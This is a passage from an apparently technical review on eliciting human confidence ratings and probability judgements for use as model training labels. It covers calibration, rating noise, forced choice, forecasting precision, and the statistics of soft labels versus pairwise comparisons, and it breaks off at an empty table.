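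Arnold, Johnston and colleagues, in *On why we lack confidence in some signal-detection-based analyses of confidence*, question the calculation's assumption that repeated views of the same thing produce normally distributed experiences. If strong but misleading evidence is more common than a normal curve predicts, people will make more high-confidence errors, and the calculation will wrongly count these as rating noise. Those errors would be just as harmful in training data, but a better rating method would not prevent them.

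### Whether longer scales make ratings worse

People using a scale with more options have to keep more boundaries between options steady, which might add noise to their ratings. Benjamin, Tullis and Lee (2013) tested this with a memory experiment in which people judged whether they had studied each word earlier. Different groups used scales with two, four or eight options, and the longer scales ran from "sure no" to "sure yes". The longer the scale, the worse people appeared to be at telling studied words from new ones.

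Tekin and Roediger (2017), in *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship between confidence and accuracy in recognition memory*, point out that the scale replaced the yes-or-no answer in the 2013 experiment, whereas confidence researchers usually ask for yes or no first and then for a rating. They found that the range of the scale made no difference to how well confidence tracked accuracy. Anyone collecting labels can keep the rating scale from interfering with the verdict by asking for the verdict first.

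Psychologists also disagree about how much criterion noise, or variation in the boundary between responses, memory judgements contain. Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009) tried to isolate it by asking people to judge groups of words. Averaging over a group reduces the noise in the evidence from memory but not the criterion noise, so the improvement with larger groups indicates the size of each. Kellen, Klauer and Singmann reanalysed the data, ran new experiments and doubted that criterion noise mattered much. Benjamin (2013) defended the original conclusion in *Where is the criterion noise in recognition?*, and the critics restated their case in *On the Measurement of Criterion Noise in Signal Detection Theory* (2013).

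Research on questionnaires suggests that people do not use every option on a long scale properly. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* examined answers to questions about well-being. Researchers can estimate the level of well-being at which people move from one answer to the next, and these levels should rise along the scale. Up to 17% of these levels were out of order on scales with four options, up to 48% with six, and up to 63% with eleven.

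These results fit the experiments on absolute judgement, where finer scales neither increased nor reduced the information in the judgements. A long scale is reasonable if the expert gives a verdict first, because an engineer can bin the ratings later. But it is harder to justify treating each point on the scale as meaningful.

### What carries over into a rating

Rahnev and colleagues (2015) found that one confidence rating influences the next, a question the experiments with tones did not settle. They called the effect confidence leak. Shekhar and Rahnev describe one of the 2015 experiments, in which 26 people each saw 400 one-second displays of 40 letters. The letters were Xs and Os, coloured red or blue. People first judged which letter was more common and rated their confidence from 1 to 4, then did the same for the colours.

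Rahnev and colleagues had people judge letters and colours and rate their confidence in each judgement. People who had just given a high rating for the letters tended to give a higher one for the colours, even though the two were independent and an easy letter judgement did not imply an easy colour judgement. A lapse of attention could lower both ratings, but the researchers concluded that lapses did not explain the effect. Carry-over between sounds had been weaker when the sounds were dissimilar, but confidence carried over even between two different questions. It therefore makes sense to shuffle the records for each annotator when collecting confidence ratings too. If annotators answer several questions about each record, the order of the questions should also vary.

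The consequences of a decision can also affect confidence ratings. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, a 2025 paper, describes two experiments, with 204 people in total, that tried to bias people towards one answer. Some of the manipulations made one answer more common, which is a good reason to be more confident in it. Another only made one answer pay more, which has no bearing on whether it is correct, but this also affected people's confidence. A clinician who would be blamed more for missing an illness than for a false alarm might similarly report a higher risk than the evidence supports.

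### How stable a person's ratings are

Some people tend to give higher confidence ratings than others, and these differences last. Rahnev measured their stability in 70 people over six days using the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences between people stay the same from day to day. For average confidence, it was above 0.86, even when calculated from only 50 trials a day. *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* reports a correlation of 0.86 for 120 people who completed a 40-trial test 15 times over eight weeks.

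If an annotator consistently rates high or low, an engineer can partly correct this bias, for instance by subtracting each annotator's average when everyone has rated a similar mix of cases. This makes annotators easier to compare, but it does not calibrate their ratings.

It is much harder to measure how well a person's ratings separate right decisions from wrong ones. The M-Ratio, one measure of this, had a day-to-day correlation of only 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400. A simpler measure, the difference between average confidence in right and wrong decisions, was more reliable, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.75 for the same numbers of trials, but it depends strongly on how hard the task is. A short screening test would therefore be a poor way to find the annotators whose ratings deserve the most weight.

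The correlations could be low even if individual ratings are informative, because people with similar ability are hard to rank consistently. Rahnev found that odd-numbered and even-numbered trials from the same data set gave very similar scores for each person, with correlations above 0.83 for every measure at 100 trials. However, both retest studies compared people's overall scores rather than two ratings of the same case.

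### Asking which decision a person trusts more

Pascal Mamassian, Vincent de Gardelle and others have developed an alternative to ratings called confidence forced choice. A person makes two decisions in a row, such as which way each of two patterns tilts, and then chooses the decision they think is more likely to be correct. This comparison doesn't require a rating scale.

*Confidence in incomplete visual search*, a 2025 study that used the method, gives two reasons for preferring it to ratings. People do not have to turn a feeling of confidence into an arbitrary number, and the experimenter can compare confidence in two stimuli directly. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a 2024 review, adds that if the two kinds of stimulus appear in random order, a habit of choosing the first or second decision does not favour either kind. People who rate everything high can therefore give the same answers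 as people who rate everything low.

When people choose which of their decisions they are more confident in, their choices reflect accuracy. In *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, people were more sensitive to differences between stimuli in the decisions they chose than in those they rejected. But ratings also track accuracy within a person, so this result does not show that either method is better.

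Forced choice does not reduce the noise in the evidence. In the example with a d′ of 1.5, even a perfect comparison between a right decision and a wrong one would favour the right one only 73% of the time. Comparisons derived from ratings with an M-Ratio of 0.8 reached 69%. Forced choice could therefore gain at most about four percentage points over ratings, and less if comparing two decisions added noise of its own, for example because the person had partly forgotten the first.

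In *Confidence in auditory perceptual completion*, 20 listeners judged whether tones were continuous or interrupted. They were almost always right about tones played without noise. Yet when they compared one of these judgements with a judgement about a tone with noise, they chose the one without noise as more certain only 82.5% of the time. In some of the other cases, they may have been sincerely confident in an illusion, since noise can make an interrupted tone sound continuous.

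People's expectations can also bias forced choice. *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence*, from December 2025, tested the common expectation that objects move slowly. The experimenters matched how often people gave each answer when this expectation was relevant and when it was not, but people's confidence choices still favoured evidence that agreed with it. A clinician who expects a certain kind of patient to be ill could show the same bias whether comparing two records or rating them separately.

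The argument for forced choice in these studies is based on its design, not on a direct test of reliability. In a direct test, the same people would rate and compare the same decisions, then repeat both tasks later, and researchers would measure which answers changed more. Researchers would also need to account for the time each method takes, because a forced choice produces one comparison from two decisions, while each new rating can be compared with all the earlier ones.

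## Studies of stated probabilities: systematic errors and the value of precise numbers

Psychologists have also asked people for the probability that a statement with a definite answer is true, such as that Finland has more inhabitants than Zambia or that a candidate will win an election. Researchers can look for bias by comparing many of these probabilities with the answers. They have found large biases in some people and settings and very small ones in others.

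### Checking ratings against outcomes

Suppose a clinician rates each of 200 patients' risk of illness, and blood tests later show which of them were ill. To measure calibration, a researcher groups the patients by rating and compares each rating with the share of that group who were ill.

| Clinician's rating | Patients | Found to be ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 30% | 40 | 14 | 35% |
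| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% |

The average rating is 50% and half of the patients were ill, so the clinician neither overstates nor understates risk on average. But the low ratings are too low and the high ratings are too high.

A common overall measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the rating and the outcome, which counts as 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. Lower is better. The score splits into three parts:

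Brier score = average (r − f)² − average (f − b)² + b(1 − b)

Here r is a patient's rating, f is the share ill among patients with that rating, and b is the share ill among all patients. For this clinician, the score is 0.005 − 0.045 + 0.25 = 0.21. The first term is the calibration error. The second measures how well the ratings separate patients with different risks, and the third depends only on how common the illness is.

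If a clinician rated everyone 50%, the ratings would have no calibration error but would be useless, with a Brier score of 0.25. Perfectly recalibrating the ratings in the table would only reduce the score from 0.21 to 0.205. Most of the remaining error comes from the clinician's inability to tell some patients apart, which adjusting the numbers cannot fix.

### Four shapes of miscalibration

Following Griffin and Brenner (2004), de Vries and Thierens distinguish four shapes of miscalibration and simulate each with a formula. Ratings can be too high across the whole scale (overprediction) or too low (underprediction). They can also be too extreme, as in the table (overextremity), or too moderate, with low risks rated too high and high risks too low (underextremity). The shape can differ between individuals in the same profession. De Vries and Thierens cite research on nurses that found both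 overprediction and underprediction.

Many experiments cannot distinguish all four shapes because they ask people to choose one of two answers and then rate their confidence in it from 50% to 100%. On that scale, a rating that is too high is also too extreme, and psychologists call both errors "overconfidence". Someone checking risk ratings from 0 to 100 should look at the two halves of the scale separately.

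If a single curve describes all of a person's errors, each of these shapes preserves the order of the ratings. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe this pattern in tests of knowledge. People are right more often when they give higher ratings, but the numbers do not match how often they are right, perhaps partly because people have to turn a feeling into a number. This is some of the best support for Heim and Hauskrecht's view that the order of ratings is more reliable than their values.

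Other biases do change the order. Griffin and Tversky (1992) proposed that people pay too much attention to how striking the evidence is (its strength) and too little to how much of it there is or how reliable it is (its weight). If a coin is equally likely to favour heads 60:40 or tails 60:40, three heads in three spins make it 77% likely that the coin favours heads. Ten heads in seventeen spins give the same probability, because only the surplus of heads over tails matters. Tversky (1990), reporting on this work in *Decision Under Conflict*, says that people gave probabilities that were too high for small, one-sided samples and too low for large, balanced ones.

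He and Griffin also had people predict how they and someone they had just met would play a series of games. People were clearly overconfident about the other person and slightly underconfident about themselves. A clinician with the same tendency would rate a patient with one dramatic test result too high and a patient with many mild signs too low. Training on the order of the clinician's ratings would preserve this mistake.

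The way a question is asked can also reverse how people rank two options. Tversky describes an experiment that offered people an 8/9 chance of winning $4 or a 1/9 chance of winning $40. When asked to choose, 71% took the safer bet, but when asked for a selling price for each bet, 67% put a higher price on the riskier one. He attributes this to people giving more weight to the prizes when they answer in dollars. These are judgements of value rather than probability, but they show that a comparison derived from separate ratings can differ systematically from one people make directly, even without random noise.

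### Hard and easy questions

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people tend to be overconfident on sets of questions where they get fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell (1996) explain it with signal detection theory, arguing that people do not move the boundaries between their ratings far enough when difficulty changes. In the earlier example of tilted patterns, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5, evidence of 1.96 justified being 95% sure. The same evidence would justify being only 81% sure if the patterns became fainter and d′ fell to 0.75, and 99% sure if d′ rose to 2.5. A viewer who kept the 95% boundary at 1.96 would be overconfident about faint patterns and underconfident about clear ones.

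*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) argues that much of the effect is a statistical artefact. One cause is the limited scale, on which people who get everything right cannot appear overconfident and people who are guessing between two answers cannot appear underconfident. A second cause is that researchers calculate overconfidence by subtracting the percentage of correct answers from average confidence. If people are 75% sure and would get 75% right in the long run, they look overconfident by 5 points on a test where they happen to get 70%, and underconfident by 5 points on one where they get 80%. Correcting for both problems reduced the effect in the laboratory's own data by about two-thirds, and what remained could have been due to chance.

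Juslin and colleagues also reviewed 130 data sets from general-knowledge tests. In 35 of them, the researchers had drawn questions at random from a defined set, such as all pairs of large German cities. In the other 95, the questions were hand-picked or the selection method was not reported. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but people got 72% right on the random questions and only 64% on the others, so they were overconfident by 1 percentage point on the random questions and 9 on the rest. The difference arises because quiz writers like surprising facts, which mislead people who reason sensibly from what they know.

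Griffin and Tversky had objected that random questions were simply easier, so Juslin and colleagues compared random and selected sets on which people got about 65% right. Overconfidence was 5 points for the random questions and 10 for the selected ones, so both difficulty and selection seem to matter. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, had already defended the finding of overconfidence against the claim that it was mostly an artefact, though Juslin and colleagues complain that this and similar studies relied on hard questions.

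The dispute concerns people answering quizzes outside their profession, but selection is also a problem in data labelling. Engineers often save money by sending experts only the cases that are difficult for a model. A clinician whose ratings are calibrated for ordinary patients could look badly overconfident on these cases, and a correction based on them would be wrong for other patients.

### How random noise can look like bias

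Studies that group judgements by the true probability usually find them too moderate, while studies that group them by the stated probability usually find them too extreme. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. It then reproduced both with a model in which people judge accurately but random error affects the numbers they report.

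For example, suppose a clinician sees 300 patients, 100 each with a real risk of 10%, 50% and 90%. The clinician judges every patient's risk correctly, but one time in five a slip changes a 10% or 90% patient's rating to 50%. Slips also change a 50% patient's rating to 10% one time in five and to 90% one time in five.

| Patients' real risk | Rated 10% | Rated 50% | Rated 90% | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
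| 10% | 80 | 20 | 0 | 18% |
| 50% | 20 | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 20 | 80 | 82% |
| **Share ill among those rated** | **18%** | **50%** | **82%** | |

The bottom row makes the clinician look overconfident. Of the patients rated 90%, only 82% are ill, because 20 of them had a real risk of 50%. The right-hand column makes the same clinician look underconfident. Patients with a real risk of 90% get an average rating of 82%, because slips can only move their ratings down.

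The general reason, given in *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017), is that estimates of something extreme have more room to err towards the middle than away from it. The overconfidence in the bottom row can arise even without a limited scale, because when ratings are noisy and middling cases are common, noise will push some middling cases up into the highest ratings.

The right-hand column matters more for training a model. If a model fitted to the ratings can tell the three kinds of patient apart, it will predict these averages of 18%, 50% and 82%, which are too moderate. In the calibration table, which is the usual check on an annotator, the ratings look too extreme instead.

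Repeated ratings help distinguish the two explanations. If the clinician rated the same 300 patients again with new random errors, the patients first rated 90% would average about 76% the second time. If the clinician instead repeated every rating exactly, and only 82% of the patients rated 90% were ill, the discrepancy would be due to bias.

### Forecasters who use precise numbers well

People who state probabilities as part of their job can be very good at it. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported that US weather forecasters gave reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1981), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the research up to 1980 and also judged weather forecasters quite well calibrated, noting that they usually had several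 years of practice.

Politics is a harder test for forecasters than weather, which follows physical laws and which they can measure with good instruments. The Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that the project's forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%, and by about 1% if they had received training and worked in teams.

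Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used the tournament to test whether the exact numbers carried information. They had 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They divided the scale into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much the Brier score worsened on each question. With three bins, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table gives the average loss across questions, with the median in brackets.

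| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Loss with 7 bins | Loss with 3 bins | Loss with 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

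Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their losses from rounding look large in relative terms partly because their scores were already so good. If someone gives an event a 2% chance and it does not happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding 2% to about 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, raises the score to 0.0051, which is nearly thirteen times as high but an increase of only about 0.005.

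The losses with two bins also come partly from the study's method. A forecast of 50% falls on the boundary between the bins, so Friedman and colleagues moved it at random to 25% or 75%, which adds an avoidable error.

The untrained people working alone were the group most like typical annotators. Rounding their estimates to seven bins lost almost no accuracy, but rounding to three lost a noticeable amount. These results favour keeping more detail than "low", "medium" and "high", but give little reason to distinguish 71% from 74% in such a person's ratings.

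The placement of the bins matters as well as their number. US intelligence guidelines also use seven categories, but the lowest and highest are narrow, covering probabilities up to 5% and from 95% upward. Under that scheme, the superforecasters' average loss fell from 40.4% to 6.1%. An engineer who bins the ratings of skilled experts should therefore use narrow bins near the ends.

Less skilled forecasters' fine distinctions are least trustworthy at the ends of the scale. Friedman and colleagues repeated the analysis with a logarithmic score, which is the cross-entropy between a forecast and the outcome and penalizes confident mistakes severely. For everyone except superforecasters, rounding the forecasts in the lowest and highest of seven equal bins, which changes a 99% to 93%, for example, improved this score by 7.5% at the median.

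Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person's forecasts could support, meaning the smallest number at which rounding no longer caused a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3. The regression estimate is about 3.6 for a male forecaster of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster. This is close to the number of tones people can name, but the two figures measure different things. Small losses are harder to detect when someone has made fewer forecasts, so 3.6 is a cautious estimate rather than a limit on what people can judge.

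Participants in the tournament gave precise numbers rather than words or coarse categories, and the study coarsened those numbers afterwards. It therefore measures what is lost by binning. It doesn't test training on only the order of the ratings, which discards more, since even seven rounded values keep the approximate size of the gaps between ratings.

### What annotators lack

Weather forecasters find out within a day or so whether it rained. Tournament forecasters learned the outcome of each question, made at least 25 predictions a year and knew that organisers were scoring them. An annotator labelling old patient records may never learn any of the outcomes, earns the same however carefully they choose each rating, and may do the work for only a few days.

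The tournament's organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to a one-hour online course on base rates, cognitive biases and similar topics, and some to teams. In the regression, training raised the number of bins a person's forecasts could support by about 0.7, and teamwork by about 0.4. Answering more questions was associated with a larger increase, but Friedman and colleagues could not tell how much of it came from practice and how much from small losses being easier to detect with more answers. Once the researchers accounted for accuracy, education, numeracy and scores on reasoning tests made almost no difference. A hospital thus has some reason to train its annotators, but the most highly educated ones will not necessarily give the most precise ratings.

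Training on one kind of question may not help with another. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to give calibrated probabilities, though about a third of them already used probabilities well on some tasks. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Practice on quiz questions with known answers, though easy to arrange, is therefore a weaker substitute for feedback on real patients.

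Annotators may have an easier task than forecasters. Friedman and colleagues expect forecasting to be harder than judging the present, because the future adds uncertainty, whereas a clinician reading a complete record is judging something that has already happened. But this cannot be tested with the tournament data, and a clinician who is good at diagnosis may not be good at expressing uncertainty as a number.

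### Round numbers

Even in the tournament, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five. This rounding adds little error by itself. If the unrounded values are spread evenly, rounding them to the nearest ten adds error with a variance of about 0.0008. Juslin and colleagues estimated that the random noise in people's ratings has a variance of about 0.02, which is 24 times as large and corresponds to a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

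Avoiding round numbers does not show that someone has finer judgement. After accounting for forecasters' accuracy and other characteristics, Friedman and colleagues found that those who used multiples of ten less often did not make forecasts that justified dividing the probability scale into more bins.

Rounding causes more trouble when a model is trained on the order of ratings. If an annotator uses the eleven multiples of ten from 0 to 100 equally often, about 9% of pairs will be tied, and more will be if the annotator favours a few numbers. If an annotator usually says 70 but occasionally says 72, ranking the 72 higher may also be meaningless. Engineers can leave out pairs whose ratings differ by less than ten points.

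A rating of 50% can mean two things. One clinician may use it for patients who have an even chance of being ill, and another may use it to say "I have no idea". If the illness affects one patient in twenty, a clinician with no idea should say 5%, so treating the 50% as a probability would greatly overstate the risk. With outcome labels, an engineer can check whether the illness rate among patients rated exactly 50% falls between the rates for those rated 40% and 60%. Without outcome labels, offering a separate "don't know" button is safer.

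### Correcting one person's ratings

If outcome labels exist for some of an annotator's past cases, an engineer can fit a curve that converts the annotator's ratings into better probabilities. A simple version works in log-odds:

log[q/(1 − q)] = a + b log[p/(1 − p)]

Here p is the original rating and q is the corrected one. A negative a lowers ratings that are too high, and a positive a raises ratings that are too low. A value of b below 1 makes overly extreme ratings more moderate, and a value above 1 makes overly moderate ratings more extreme. For example, if a is 0 and b is 0.6, 95% becomes 85% and 50% stays the same.

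Such curves should have few adjustable parameters, because there are few known outcomes for any one rater. In the first table of this section, 32 of the 40 patients rated 90% were ill. Even if the clinician's 90% ratings were exactly right, 32 or fewer of the 40 would be ill about 4% of the time by chance, and a single rating level usually has fewer outcomes than this. A curve with one or two parameters pools the outcomes from the whole scale. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) uses just one parameter, even though it corrects entire probability distributions, such as an economist's probabilities for different ranges of inflation.

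There is much less evidence on how well a curve fitted to one annotator's past ratings works on that annotator's new cases. Perception experiments have found stable differences in people's average confidence, which is encouraging because a lasting habit is easier to correct. But because of the hard-easy effect, a curve fitted on easy patients may push ratings for hard ones the wrong way. Such a curve also leaves the order of an annotator's ratings unchanged, so it cannot correct a bias towards striking evidence.

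Correcting noisy ratings can make them worse training targets. For the clinician whose ratings sometimes slipped, a standard correction would replace 90% with 82% and 10% with 18%, to match the shares of patients with each rating who were ill. Each corrected rating is a better forecast on its own, but a model trained on the corrected ratings would predict about 76% for patients whose real risk is 90%, compared with 82% if it had used the original ratings. To make the model's predictions match the real risks, the engineer would have to move the ratings outwards, replacing 90% with 100% and 10% with 0%.

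The Good Judgment Project did something similar. Friedman and colleagues report that it won the tournament by averaging many people's forecasts, giving more weight to those with good records, and then making the average more extreme. It made this adjustment even though individual forecasters were, if anything, slightly overconfident. Noise is only one possible reason for the adjustment, since people who each know different facts should also be more confident together than any of them is alone.

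Training on the original ratings and correcting the model afterwards is often safer. In the example, the model's predictions of 18%, 50% and 82% correspond to real risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. A curve fitted to predictions and outcomes would recover those risks whether the error came from noise or from raters consistently giving moderate ratings. Fitting the curve requires known outcomes for a few hundred patients, ideally ones who were not in the model's training data and who resemble those it will be used on.

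## Statistical theory: what a rating, a class label and a comparison are each worth

A rating and an outcome label are both imperfect measurements of a patient's real probability of being ill. Ratings may be biased, while an outcome label is unbiased but very noisy, since it can only be 0 or 1. If we know roughly how large the noise and bias are, we can calculate which of the two measurements is the better training target.

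### Noise averages out, but bias does not

Suppose patients of a certain kind have a true probability q of being ill, and a clinician's ratings of them scatter randomly around q + b, where b is the clinician's bias. Under squared error, as explained earlier, the best prediction is the average rating, q + b. The same is true under cross-entropy, because that loss is linear in the rating, so the average loss over many ratings equals the loss for the average rating.

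Random noise therefore leaves the best prediction unchanged and only slows learning. The chance error in an average of n ratings shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Collecting more ratings does not reduce the bias b, and the model learns it.

Whether noise in the ratings averages out depends on the loss. If an engineer converts ratings to log-odds and fits those with squared error, the model learns the average log-odds. Ratings of 0.5 and 0.9 average 0.7, but their average log-odds correspond to 0.75, so noise alone can shift the target from 0.7 to 0.75.

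The same formulas apply to outcome labels. The label is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its average is q, and both losses are smallest on average when the model predicts q. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) calls such losses "proper". It contrasts them with the hinge loss of support vector machines, which trains a model to predict whether a patient's probability is above or below 50%, but not the probability itself.

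An outcome label is in effect an unbiased but very noisy soft label. At the other extreme are soft labels that give the exact probability. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) includes a proof that a logistic model of the right form, trained on these exact labels, finds exactly the right weights once it has more examples than features, provided no feature is redundant. Human ratings fall between these extremes.

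### When outcome labels overtake ratings

If a patient's real probability of illness is 0.8, one outcome label has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If a clinician's ratings of that patient have a standard deviation of 0.15 and are 0.1 too high on average, the mean squared error of one rating is 0.15² + 0.1² = 0.0325, about a fifth of the outcome label's error.

For n similar patients, averaging their outcome labels gives a mean squared error of 0.16/n, and averaging their ratings gives 0.01 + 0.0225/n.

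| Patients averaged | Error with outcome labels | Error with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1600 | 0.0325 |
| 5 | 0.0320 | 0.0145 |
| 13 | 0.0123 | 0.0117 |
| 14 | 0.0114 | 0.0116 |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.0102 |

Ratings win up to 13 patients and outcome labels from 14. In general, if v is the variance of the ratings, the two are equal at

n = [q(1 − q) − v] / b²

Because the bias b is squared, halving it to 0.05 moves the break-even point from about 14 patients to about 55. Without any bias, ratings would always be the better choice here, and each would be worth about seven outcome labels. The 0.65 rating could be worth twenty class labels if it were exactly right, but with this much noise it would be worth about ten.

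Ratings help most with uncertain cases. For a patient whose real probability is 0.98, an outcome label has a variance of only 0.0196, so one label would be less noisy than one rating with a standard deviation of 0.15 (a variance of 0.0225). But ratings may also vary less near the ends of the scale, which would reduce the label's advantage.

In a real dataset, n is roughly the number of patients who determine each prediction, not the total number. When least squares fits a linear model with d weights to N patients, label noise adds variance to the predictions that averages d/N times the variance of a single label, so N/d corresponds to n. With 20 weights, and if all patients resembled the one in the example, outcome labels would become better training targets than ratings at about 275 patients.

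With 14 of each kind of data and independent errors, a simple average of the two estimates has a mean squared error of about 0.006, half that of either estimate alone.

For problems with many classes, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022) similarly conclude in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* that soft labels are most useful when examples are scarce, and that hard labels are a reasonable choice for very large datasets, partly because they are cheaper. They count how many statements of the form "x is closer to y than to z" a set of labels implies. Ten hard labels spread over ten classes imply 180 such statements, while ten soft labels imply 900.

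Their allowance for noise is too generous, though. If a fraction ε of the statements is wrong, they multiply the count by 1 − ε, so pure guesswork would be credited with half as much information as perfect answers. Their count also doesn't account for bias.

### Why verdict labels are different

The break-even calculation does not apply to verdict labels. A verdict label records whether the clinician's own judgement is above a threshold, such as "at risk" for anything above 50%, and is not a random draw from the patient's real probability.

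Suppose an unbiased clinician's estimates for a patient whose true risk is 80% are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If estimates above 50% are recorded as "at risk", the patient will get that label about 98% of the time. A model trained on these labels learns to predict 98%, and collecting more labels only brings its prediction closer to that figure. With the same noise, patients whose true risk is 60% would be labelled "at risk" about 75% of the time.

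For the clinician with a bias of 0.1, 99.6% of verdicts on the patient at 0.8 would be "at risk". The average of n such verdicts has a mean squared error of about 0.038 + 0.004/n, compared with 0.01 + 0.0225/n for the average of n ratings. The ratings have a lower error for every n, even though they come from the same biased judgements.

A more consistent clinician gives less informative verdicts. If the standard deviation fell to 0.05, the clinician would call patients with a 60% risk "at risk" 98% of the time and patients with an 80% risk almost always. The verdicts would hardly distinguish the two groups, but the ratings would separate them easily.

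Verdict labels have an advantage if the model only needs to reproduce the yes or no. For the patient at 0.8, the unbiased clinician's verdict is on the correct side of 50% about 98% of the time, but an outcome label is only 80% of the time. A hospital that wants a model to flag patients at its clinicians' usual threshold could therefore need fewer verdicts than outcomes.

### How often noisy ratings reverse the order

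Training on order removes any distortion that only stretches or squeezes a person's scale, but does not protect against noise. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √2, or 0.21. The table shows how often two patients are ranked in the wrong order, assuming normally distributed noise.

| Gap between the patients' average ratings | Wrong order, one rating each | Wrong order, four ratings each |
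|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41% | 32% |
| 0.10 | 32% | 17% |
| 0.20 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.30 | 8% | 0.2% |

The last row is for patients whose true values are 0.65 and 0.95, where the error is 8%. Reducing the error to 8% for patients only 0.05 apart would take 36 ratings of each patient.

The correct order is more common than the wrong one whatever the gap between two items, so a model with enough pairs can learn it. But many pairs in a typical dataset are so close together that their observed order is nearly random and adds little information. Discarding the numbers and training on order therefore helps with distorted scales, but not when the main problem is random noise.

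### Recovering scores from comparisons

The error rate of comparisons gives information about how far apart two items are. If people put A above B 92% of the time and C above D only 59% of the time, A and B are probably further apart than C and D. Two standard models turn such percentages into scores. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats both as versions of one rule, in which the probability of choosing item i over item j depends only on the difference between their scores, wᵢ − wⱼ.

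Thurstone: P(i over j) = Φ((wᵢ − wⱼ)/σ)

Bradley-Terry: P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵢ − wⱼ)/σ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. In Thurstone's model, a person perceives the difference between two scores plus some normally distributed noise, and reports only the sign of the result. The model describes the comparisons in the table above, with σ equal to 0.21. An error rate of 8% then implies that the scores differ by about 1.4σ, or 0.30.

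Bradley-Terry replaces the normal curve in Thurstone's model with a logistic one, and in practice the two models are hard to tell apart. If people put A above B 76% of the time and B above C equally often, Thurstone's model predicts they will put A above C 92% of the time, and Bradley-Terry predicts 91%. Bradley-Terry is easier to compute and underlies most reward models for language models.

Neither model can recover the scores completely. Adding 0.2 to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged, so Shah and colleagues fix the average score at zero. They also assume that σ is known, since doubling σ and every score would produce the same answers. If people always agreed about a pair, the percentages would show which item was higher but not by how much.

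Comparisons alone cannot give a probability or a threshold, because patients with risks of 5% and 35% could produce the same comparisons as patients with risks of 65% and 95%.

### When to compare and when to score

People may make fewer mistakes when comparing two things directly than when rating each separately, so comparisons may be more informative than ratings. Ratings are always at least as informative as comparisons derived from them, because anyone can convert ratings into an order but not the reverse. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that this argument doesn't cover elicited comparisons, which are new answers.

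The analysis of whether to collect ratings or comparisons assumes that a rating is the item's true score plus normal noise with standard deviation σ_c, that comparisons follow Thurstone's model with noise σ, and that neither is biased. With n answers spread evenly over d items, the mean squared error per item is σ_c²d/n for ratings. For comparisons, it is σ²d/n times a factor that depends on the noise and the range of the scores but not on n or d. Which method has the lower error therefore doesn't depend on the number of answers, once there are enough for the theorem to apply.

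The theorem does not locate the dividing line. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and σ is 1, the upper limit on the factor is more than 500 million times the lower limit.

When items have nearly equal scores, a bare "higher" or "lower" keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information in a noisy measurement of their difference, but each answer gives information about two items instead of one. Comparisons therefore give the smaller error if the noise in a comparison, σ, is below about 1.13 times the noise in a rating, σ_c. A person who compared two items by silently rating both would have a σ of 1.41σ_c, and would need to give 57% more answers to match the accuracy of ratings. By this measure, comparisons are worthwhile only if comparing two items directly is more accurate than rating each one.

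Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned each of 100 workers to either give numbers or choose between two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons.

| Task | Errors in elicited comparisons | Errors in derived comparisons |
|---|---|---|
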